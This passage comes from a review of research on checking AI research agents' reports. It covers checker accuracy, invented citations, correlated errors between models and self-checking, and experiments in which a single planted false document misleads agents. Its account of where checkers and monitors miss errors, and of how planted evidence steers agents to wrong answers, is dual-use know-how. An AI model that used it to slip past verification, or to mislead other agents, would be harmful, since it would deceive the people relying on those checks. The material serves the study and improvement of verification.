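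Wang, Wang and colleagues instead checked whether statements were true, cited or not, by searching the web for evidence. Their checker judged 59% to 82% of statements right. The average report had about two to nine wrong statements and four to 17 for which the evidence was insufficient. The score therefore depends heavily on how one counts missing evidence, as with FineVerify's "not found" label. Human experts agreed with the checker on 73% of 80 statements. Another expert, helped by GPT-5.2, re-examined 20 disagreements and found the checker right in 14.

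Some systems check reports against both the cited sources and the wider web. *DailyReport* (2026) describes a test that searches the web to decide whether each claim is true and separately measures whether the claim matches its cited page. ReportBench, which Ding and colleagues discuss in their survey, checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web. ReportBench therefore covers the whole report, but a cited statement can still pass if it repeats an error from its source.

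### How DeepFact-Eval checks a claim

DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' checker, tests claims against the wider literature:

1. **Context.** It reads the report to work out what the claim refers to.
2. **Broad searches.** It writes up to five search queries on different aspects of the claim.
3. **Summaries.** It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarizes each one. It keeps at most 40 sources.
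4. **Follow-up questions.** It asks each document about details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary.
5. **Decision.** If the evidence is sufficient, it gives a verdict with reasons. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, for at most two rounds in total.

One of the test claims shows why step 4 matters. A report described a study of 245 users of the language app Duolingo, in which grit, motivation and age were among the factors associated with better listening scores. To plant an error, Huang and colleagues changed the sentence to call grit the "primary factor", with little influence from the other two. A summary that mentions grit and listening scores could seem to support the false version. Asking how grit compared with motivation and age in the study would expose the error.

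DeepFact-Eval can check a report without the research agent's record because its questions, unlike DeepVerifier's, come from the claim and the documents the checker has found.

### Rejecting too much or accepting too much

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 sentences from 15 reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. One was SAFE, a 2024 method that splits text into single facts, searches Google for each one and judges it from the short extracts in the results. Another was GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent they adapted to check claims.

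They report precision and recall for supported claims, so their "recall" is the share of those claims that a checker accepted, not its catch rate. The catch rates and false alarms below are calculated from their figures, which imply about 381 supported and 240 unsupported claims. All the checkers ran on GPT-4.1 except the one in the last row.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Unsupported claims rejected | Supported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
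|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 61% | 0% | 0% | none |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 77% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | 77.9% | 62% | 12% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | not given |

SAFE caught as many bad claims as the best version of DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected most of the good ones, so it was less accurate than accepting every claim would have been. SAFE tends to reject a claim when it finds no support, and a short extract rarely contains all the evidence for a claim in a research report, because that evidence is often spread across a paper.

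Long sentences make this worse, because one rejected fact is enough to reject the whole sentence. If a sentence contained four correct facts and SAFE had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it would reject 59% of such sentences.

GPT-Researcher had the opposite problem. It accepted almost every good claim but also 78% of the bad ones, because it treated documents on the same topic as evidence for the claim. A larger search budget raised the cost to $0.28 per claim, and accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%.

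DeepFact-Eval avoided both extremes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its follow-up questions, but they report no test of the system without those questions, and the full version also uses about ten times as many input tokens as GPT-Researcher. The version that checks ten claims together is a fairer comparison because it costs only slightly more than GPT-Researcher. It caught 56% of bad claims, while GPT-Researcher caught 22%, which suggests that the design matters as well as the budget.

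DeepFact-Eval can still rely on a secondary source. One report claimed that some researchers propose training dedicated models to score long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because it found a paper that attributed such a proposal to earlier work. But the earlier work had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a dedicated one. DeepFact-Eval could have found this by reading the earlier work itself.

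### What it costs to check a whole report

At $1.16 per claim, a report with 200 claims would cost $232 to check. These figures use OpenAI's prices from December 2025. Checking related claims in groups of ten, with shared evidence, lowers the total to about $42.

Grouping claims lowered DeepFact-Eval's accuracy by seven points. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal, but nearly all of it was in catching errors. The checker missed about 44 of every 100 unsupported claims with groups of ten, compared with 23 without grouping. Sanayei and colleagues' checker, Sauron, also shares evidence between criteria, with no loss of accuracy, but it judges each criterion separately. Perhaps DeepFact-Eval could likewise share documents between claims but judge each claim separately. Another option is to check the most important claims one at a time and group the rest.

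Even the best version leaves the reader some work. If 20 of the 200 claims are unsupported, the checker, at the GPT-5 rates, would flag about 16 of them and about 15 good claims. The reader could then look closely at about 31 claims instead of 200, but about half of the flags would be false alarms, and the checker would miss about four unsupported claims.

### Experts miss many errors too

To measure a catch rate, we have to know which claims are wrong. Research reports don't have reference answers like GAIA's, so someone has to judge every claim. Huang and colleagues found that specialists are surprisingly bad at this.

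The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the fields they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three they felt most confident judging. The students knew that their batches contained hidden test claims and that full payment depended on passing them.

The final test set contained 143 of these hidden claims. Huang and colleagues had planted an error in 120 of them, such as a swapped citation or an exaggerated finding. The other 23 were narrow claims that they had confirmed against the cited source. Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

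The experts then reviewed the work of SmolAgents, a general research agent, followed by DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5. When an agent disagreed with the current answer key, it submitted its verdict and reasons, and the expert decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

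The next table shows what happened to the hidden claims in the first round. The shares don't sum exactly to 100% because of rounding.

| Expert's verdict | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 44.8% | 13.3% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 22.4% | 0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0% | 2.8% |
| Wrong before and after | 5.6% | 11.2% |

When the experts were right and the agent was wrong, the experts usually kept their own verdict. But on 11.2% of the claims, the expert and the agent were both wrong, and the experts corrected none of these errors. The procedure reviews only disputes, so an error shared by the expert and the agent stays in the key until a later agent challenges it.

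The experts were wrong on 39.2% of the claims and the agent on 27.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10.7% of them (0.392 × 0.273), close to the actual 11.2%. The agent therefore seems to have had different blind spots from the experts, which helps explain why its arguments were so useful to them.

### What a flawed answer key does to a catch rate

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and experts miss 40% of these but make no other mistakes. Their answer key lists 180 claims as unsupported and 820 as supported. A perfect checker rejects all 300, but 120 of those rejections count as false alarms, for a false-alarm rate of about 15%. A worse checker that misses the same errors as the experts rejects only 180, so it gets a perfect score despite catching only 60% of the unsupported claims.

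The problem is smaller with a better answer key. If the experts miss only 10% of the unsupported claims, the perfect checker's apparent false-alarm rate drops to about 4%. Huang and colleagues' final key was still wrong on about 9% of the hidden claims. Most of the hidden claims were planted errors, so the rate for ordinary claims could be higher or lower. A difference of a few percentage points between two good checkers may therefore come from mistakes in the key.

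The key may also favor DeepFact-Eval, because two versions of it helped shape the labels, while SAFE and GPT-Researcher did not. In the last round, the experts had to review 182 claims, presumably those on which the GPT-5 version disagreed with the key. That version disagrees with the final key on only about 80. The experts probably adopted its verdict on many of the others, although some disputes may have been over whether a claim was inconclusive or contradictory, a distinction that doesn't affect the score. If an expert accepted a wrong verdict from the agent, that verdict now counts as correct. This is unlikely to explain DeepFact-Eval's large lead over SAFE and GPT-Researcher, but it makes the 87.2% accuracy figure less certain.

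Other answer keys have errors too. On 188 claims from SciFact, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the key on 29. Huang and colleagues had experts review those 29 claims and estimated that DeepFact-Eval's real accuracy was 94.7%, not 84.6%. However, the experts didn't review claims where DeepFact-Eval and the key agreed, and both could have been wrong on some of those, so the review could only raise DeepFact-Eval's score.

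### Invented links

Invented links are much easier to measure than unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the links from two deep research agents were probably invented, compared with 4.8% of those from eight models that did a simple web search.

This gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of them. It gave 113 links per query, so each report contained about 15 invented links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, or between one and two per report, so long reports don't have to contain many invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect its design.

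In a separate test of three models on expert questions, the share of broken links also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, where a bad citation could do serious harm.

Link-checking software can remove most of these faults, but only if the model uses it properly. A small model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the software had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were broken, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The software couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to pages that were live or merely blocked. A checker that treats every failed visit as an invented source would therefore raise many false alarms.

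### Where citation errors enter the report

A claim can also lose its support inside the research system, between the page an agent read and the sentence in the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors in three open-source systems.

They first looked for sentences in the final report that needed a citation but had none that supported them. They compared each one with the material given to the orchestrator, the component that assembles the report. If the orchestrator had added something unsupported or lost a citation, they attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the component that had supplied the material.

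| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, the component that writes research notes makes mistakes far more often than the orchestrator, but most errors in the final report trace to the orchestrator. One reason may be that many faulty notes never reach the report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error. If a note was wrong and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts only the dropped citation.

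The systems also made different types of errors. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a source. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that didn't contain it.

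These results suggest that an easier first check, for anyone who has the agent's record, is to compare each sentence in the report with the agent's notes. This would reveal many lost citations and added claims without a web search. It would miss errors already in the notes, so the checker would still need to open pages for the most important claims.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors in AI-Q, using 50 research questions. They separately tested instructing the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and replacing the research notes with extracts from the original pages. Among sentences that needed a citation, each change raised the share with adequate support from about 65% to 70%, with no significant loss in the quality of the reports. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

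## What if the checker and the agent are the same or similar models?

In DeepVerifier's main test, the research agent and the checker used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same agent software. If Claude tends to trust a certain kind of website or misread a certain kind of table, it could make the same mistake as both agent and checker, and the wrong answer would pass.

Wan and colleagues note that when an agent attempts a task several times, errors from one run often recur in the others. They use narrow questions to keep the checker from redoing the task and making the same mistake. For example, the checker can search Marta Velling's CV for a paper from before 1998 without retracing the agent's steps.

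Their comparison partly supports this. With Claude used throughout, adding set questions raised the catch rate from 48% to 71%, so a checker can catch most errors even if it shares the agent's model. But the comparison doesn't show how many more errors a different model would have caught. It's also unclear why the checker missed the rest. Claude may have made the same mistake twice in some cases, while in others the question may have been weak or the search may have failed. Wan and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 and a trained version of Qwen3-8B, but report no test with one model as the agent and another as the checker.

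A fair test of whether a checker misses more errors from its own model than its general leniency would explain needs at least two models, each used as both agent and checker, in every combination. Replacing only the checker's model wouldn't be enough. If GPT-4.1 caught fewer of Claude's errors than Claude did, GPT-4.1 might just be a worse or more lenient checker.

*VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a checker for long tasks, lists several ways a model can catch its own errors. Comparing several attempts can reveal disagreements that a single attempt would not show. A checker can concentrate on one claim. A targeted look-up can find evidence that the agent missed, even though both have the same tools. Written checking instructions can point to a requirement that every attempt overlooked. DeepVerifier uses all of these methods except comparing attempts. The methods help most when the agent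 missed something. If the agent found the right page but misread it, the checker may misread it too.

### Self-checking, same-family checking and cross-family checking

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. One model answered a question and another judged whether the answer was correct. They compared three arrangements:

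- **Self-checking:** a model judges its own answers.
- **Same-family checking:** a model judges answers from its relatives, such as a large Llama 3 model judging a small one.
- **Cross-family checking:** a model judges answers from other families.

To compare pairs of models, they used a measure called *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

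Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. For DeepVerifier on GAIA-Web, verifier gain was 23 points.

The gain from checking falls quickly as the checker accepts more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and a checker accepts 80% of the right ones. If the checker also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 80% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 30 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, about 57% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only seven points.

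Self-checking produced the smallest gains, and checking by a model from a different family produced the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate checkers overall. But compared with weaker models, they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, and slightly fewer from other families.

Self-checking brought almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families in the comparison. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the two older families. If so, a second check by the same model may find few errors that the first one missed.

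They also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. A checker accepted more of the other model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. This doesn't prove that thinking alike makes a checker lenient, because two models that reach the same wrong answer by the same route will also write similar solutions. The similarity score therefore partly measures shared errors directly, though it could still help someone choose a checker.

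The DeepSeek models in the study count as a separate family from Qwen, but they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Some "cross-family" pairs are therefore related, and a checker that shares no ancestor with the agent might do better than the cross-family results suggest.

The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, and small for factual knowledge. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku against the rules, but a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it from memory. None of the models could search the web or open a source, which is a large difference from DeepVerifier.

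### Do models accept their own errors more readily?

A model that accepts many of its own wrong answers may be equally lenient with other models' answers, or its errors may convince other models too. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations. They gave six small open models questions about medical images and collected 20,394 wrong answers. Every model then judged every wrong answer, making 122,364 judgments in total. Each judgment started in a fresh context, and the checker wasn't told which model had written the answer.

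Jin and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that accounts for how lenient each checker is and how persuasive each model's errors are. All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

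A model might also favor all its own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models' preference for their own answers was seven percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong. Much of this average comes from one model, Gemma 4, for which the difference was 26 points. For the other five, the difference averaged about three points, and two of them had a weaker preference when the answer was wrong. General self-preference may therefore explain more of the effect than the average suggests.

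### Does supplying the source solve the problem?

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the checker had to judge facts from memory. When a checker can read the cited source, a faulty memory matters less. For example, a model that misremembers a vaccine's efficacy can still open the cited article and see that it is an eye study, not a vaccine study. Access to sources could therefore offset much of the disadvantage of using the same model twice for errors of memory.

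But the model still has to choose the page, read it and decide what it means for the answer, and it may have the same weaknesses each time. The medical-image study gives some idea of how serious this is, because the image is like a source that the checker always has in view. The models still accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Even when they answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79% of cases, and only about 8% of the new answers were right.

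Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model answer again without being shown the draft. If the new answer differed, the model wrote a question about what in the image would distinguish the two. A fresh copy of the model, shown the image but neither answer, answered that question, and its response determined whether to keep the draft. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted and 12% of the right ones.

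They developed this into a full method, MirageCheck, which lowered the average share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. The published figures imply that it also raised the share of right answers rejected from about 16% to 38%. Much of the improvement in catching errors therefore came from the models rejecting more answers overall, though they also became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

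This supports Wan and colleagues' argument for narrow questions, but only for questions that would get a different answer if the draft were wrong, such as the one about Velling's CV.

The extract that a checker receives matters in the same way. Jin and colleagues asked five models to check statements about whether a marked region of a medical image was left or right of the image's center, or above or below it. The models were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. These models are small, and reading a medical image is harder than reading most web pages, so a current model with a text source should do much better.

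In another setting, using a different model as the checker made little difference. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes a method that checks an agent's planned tool use against a list of criteria before the plan runs. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 85.2% of tasks when it checked its own plans and 86.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The result with Claude comes from only three trials, which ranged from 83.3% to 89.6%, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the small difference suggests that a well-defined check may depend less on which model does it.

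None of these experiments compared same-model and different-model checkers on web sources. Sources probably reduce the problem, but it is unclear by how much.

### Better agents make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without search. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Part of this gap may come from the two Qwen models being related, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend. Harder problems don't explain the trend, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

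Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models are more likely to miss something early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. A research agent's record can look sound in the same way, as in Velling's case.

The checkers often wrote their own solution and compared it with the answer. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. Wan and colleagues designed their questions to avoid this habit of redoing the task, which can cause both kinds of failure. The checker rejects the answer if it makes a different mistake from the agent or makes one where the agent was right, and it accepts a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake.

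A bigger checker didn't solve the problem. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about ten points on mathematics answers from strong models. Both checkers are old now, and a current one would catch many errors that GPT-4o missed, but it would also have to check stronger agents.

### How often do different models give the same wrong answer?

Using a checker from another developer helps only if its mistakes differ from the agent's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

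| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose among wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made them. Two strong models may therefore share more mistakes than you would expect, even if they come from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between the two models.

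Even so, the checker can catch an error on a question it would also get wrong, if its wrong answer differs from the agent's. Suppose the checker would itself get half of the agent's failed questions wrong, and would give the agent's wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would then repeat the agent's mistake on 30% of the failed questions. On the other 70% it would disagree with the agent and could reject the answer, although sometimes for the wrong reason.

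Models can agree much more often when a wrong answer is attractive. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper recommends giving models the relevant legal sources instead of relying on a vote.

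Frontier models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

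By a standard formula, the votes of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* contain about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. For the three frontier models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40). Pairs of one frontier model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a small model used as the replacement checker would make many errors of its own.

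*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss on a task closer to source checking, which includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Some of this agreement may come from wrong reference labels in the tests. When a label is wrong, models that answer correctly all appear to make the same error. Suppose two judges are each wrong 4% of the time, independently, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.46 instead of zero. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among their open judges. But those judges make many more mistakes than frontier models do, so wrong labels affect their measured correlation less.

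*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that, on a test of more than 12,000 questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on each of six others. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

Other evidence shows that agreement between different models is still useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing answers by agreement among several models worked better on all seven benchmarks than having one model judge its own candidates. A panel of strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2 Thinking, also provided a useful signal. A panel has more members than a single judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a different model. But the result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a checker from another model family usually helps, even if its errors are far from independent.

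### Why repeated checks hit a floor

Repeated checks by the same model are not independent, because some errors are much harder for it to detect than others. Running a weak checker several times and accepting an answer only if it passes every time therefore helps less than it would if the checks were independent. If each check independently missed 28% of wrong answers, three checks would miss only 0.28³, or about 2%.

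Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the share of wrong answers that pass *k* checks. Suppose a particular wrong answer passes one check with probability *a*. If the checks of that answer are independent, it passes all *k* with probability *a*ᵏ. Because *a* differs between wrong answers, the share that pass all *k* checks is the average of *a*ᵏ across all wrong answers, written E[*a*ᵏ].

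In an invented example, the checker never notices 20% of the agent's errors, so *a* is 1 for those and 0.1 for the other 80%. The share of errors that passes one check is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, close to DeepVerifier's rate of missed errors on GAIA-Web. The share that passes three checks is 0.2 × 1³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 20%.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers that pass all of them | If all errors were equally hard to catch |
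|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The first check removes most of the errors that the checker can detect. The checker will never reject 71% (20 out of 28) of the wrong answers that pass this check. After two checks, this share rises to 96%, so a third check can catch very few of the remaining errors.

If no error is certain to pass every check, more checks can keep lowering the error rate among accepted answers, but progress can still be slow. Han gives an example in which half of all answers are wrong and a wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing a check on average, but the chance varies widely from one wrong answer to another. After five checks, someone who assumed the checks were independent would expect 99.8% of the accepted answers to be right. The actual figure would be 95.3%, so about 20 times as many accepted answers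 would be wrong as expected.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but real models show a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and some employers used the same model, so not all of the gap comes from shared errors.

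Repeated checks can also make the accepted answers worse, because each check can reject more right answers while the wrong answers that the checker can't detect keep passing. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, the checker misses errors as in the table, and each check rejects 21% of right answers (DeepVerifier's rate), independently of earlier checks. Then 74% of the accepted answers are right after one check, 75% after two, 71% after three and 66% after four. In practice, the checker would often reject the same right answers again, so the decline would be slower.

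Adding a second model as a checker can help more than running the first again, even if their blind spots partly overlap. Suppose each model is unable to detect 20% of the agent's errors, but only half of those errors are the same for both. If each model checks every answer once, about 13% of wrong answers pass both checks. With either model alone, at least 20% would pass no matter how many times it ran.

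We can measure how much repeated checks would help by running the checker twice on the agent's own wrong answers. In the example, 28% of these answers pass the first check and 20.8% pass both, far more than the 7.8% expected if the checks were independent. The test needs the agent's real errors because planted errors could make the checker look better than it is. Han cites work by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they caught the same errors when these came from outside.

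To measure how often a checker accepts wrong answers, we also need to know which answers are wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes a method that instead estimates this rate by counting the checker's repeated acceptances. The estimate was 16 to 31 percentage points too low in all eight setups with Qwen models, probably because the method can't distinguish a wrong answer that passes every time from a right one.

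## What if both rely on the same misleading source?

A checker that reads the cited source can make up for a model's faulty memory, but not for errors in the source itself. Suppose a chatbot repeats Thomas Germain's made-up hot-dog ranking and a checker asks, "Does the article rank Germain first?" A competent model from any developer will correctly reply yes. Like the "yes" about Velling's profile page, this reply is no evidence that the chatbot's answer is right.

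The checker needs separate evidence, but it may read the same false page as the research agent, or a different page that copied its facts from the same origin. A tool that both systems use may also give them a wrong or incomplete account of a good source. DeepVerifier is vulnerable to all three problems because its two agents share their software and search the same web.

### One false document

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests how much damage a single false document can do. Agents attempt each of 100 research tasks with and without a false document that directly states a wrong answer. No single record states the right answer, but it follows from business records such as ledgers, rosters and compliance logs. Each task has two sets of these records, either of which is enough to work out the answer. The agent searches them together with a large collection of unrelated documents.

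One task is to find the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to match supplier codes to company names, look up when certificates expire and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. According to the records, the answer is Brindle Components. The false document is a short trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

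The table shows averages over three runs. The last column covers only the tasks that a model got right without the false document.

| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
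| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four strong models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only seven, but it could do few of the tasks to begin with. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different agent framework, so the problem isn't specific to one agent design.

The false document misled GPT-5.4 even when it didn't look authoritative. When it was an anonymous forum post with hedged wording, 54% of the model's right answers changed to the false one, compared with 83% when it was an official audit report and 84% when it was the trade review.

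### Finding contrary evidence and using it

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. The number of tasks in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16, though it still retrieved at least one true record in every task. Stopping early probably explains many of the errors, but a complete set wasn't always necessary. In the run these counts come from, GPT-5.4 got 81 tasks right without the false document, more than the 45 in which it retrieved a complete set.

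The researchers read three logs closely. In two of them, the agent gave a false answer even though it had found evidence against it. One task was to name a branch whose battery storage was online in June. The agent retrieved a record that listed one branch's battery as under maintenance, but named that branch anyway. On the other task, it chose a supplier called Rook Machining for its punctual deliveries, after twice retrieving a record of a Rook shipment that arrived 36 minutes late. It made nine searches on that task, compared with five when it had got the answer right. In the third log, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had found anything that ruled out the false answer. The researchers picked these logs as examples, so the logs don't show how common each failure is.

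A simplified version of the mathematical model in *DRNOISE* shows why a bigger search budget may not help. Suppose an agent needs *m* more records to disprove a false page, and before each search it stops and accepts the page with probability *s*. It then disproves the page with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ. If *s* is 20% and *m* is five, this probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Raising the search limit doesn't change it, because the agent stops by choice. If one record is enough, the probability of disproving the page rises to 80%.

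A good follow-up question could have that effect. For example, "Do the receiving records show a late shipment from Orison in March?" points the answering agent directly to the relevant evidence. One late shipment is enough to rule out Orison, while confirming Brindle requires checking its certificate and all three of its shipments, and ruling out the other suppliers.

### Instructions, and all the evidence at once

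The researchers then tried to make GPT-5.4 more careful. In the baseline run, it got 12 of the 100 tasks right with the false document present. A general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised this to 28. More specific instructions worked much better. The agent got 67 right when the researchers warned it that summaries may state an answer directly and told it to check any such answer against the underlying records. It got 64 right when they instead required at least two independent records supporting the answer.

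Both specific instructions describe the trap the researchers set. Developers of a real checker don't know in advance what a false page will look like, so they should expect a smaller improvement.

The test was difficult partly because the false answer was easier to read than the true one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer directly, the score rose from 12 to 63. Many true answers are stated directly on the open web, so one false page may do less damage there than in the main test.

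GPT-5.4 did best when it didn't have to search. Given all the original records at once, it got all 100 tasks right without the false document and 91 right with it. In the baseline run, 68 answers had changed from right to false. Given all the records and the false document, it got at least 59 of those 68 tasks right, because it made only nine errors in total.

These experiments test research agents, not a separate checker, so none of the figures measures how often a checker would catch an error. The experiments do support some cautious inferences. The agent answering the follow-up questions is also a research agent, so if it has to find the best supplier in the same collection, it will probably find the same false review. If it is asked whether the review names Orison, its reply will support the wrong answer. But if the questions lead it to the original records and the judge receives their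 contents, the score of 91 suggests that a capable judge would usually decide correctly.

But checking the original material isn't always enough. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared an information feed still accepted a rumour more than half the time after review by a judge with access to the original material. Several explanations can depend on the same unverified connection between true facts, and rereading those facts doesn't necessarily expose it.

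### Checking a figure against the original

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) directly compared a check that shares the agent's evidence with one that doesn't. They took numerical questions about US companies' financial filings and found the passage containing each answer. They then raised or lowered the figure in that passage by 18% or 27% and had a model answer from the altered version. One check looked for the model's answer in the altered passage, and the other in the original.

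| | Mistral-7B (60 questions) | DeepSeek-R1-8B (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the altered passage | 0% | 3% |
| Answers that the shared-evidence check flagged | 35% | 68% |
| Answers that the original-passage check flagged | 77% | 90% |

For Mistral, checking against the original passage caught 25 wrong answers that the shared check had accepted. The two passages differ only in the altered figure, so these must be the answers that repeated it. The shared check accepted them because it used the same altered passage that had caused the mistake.

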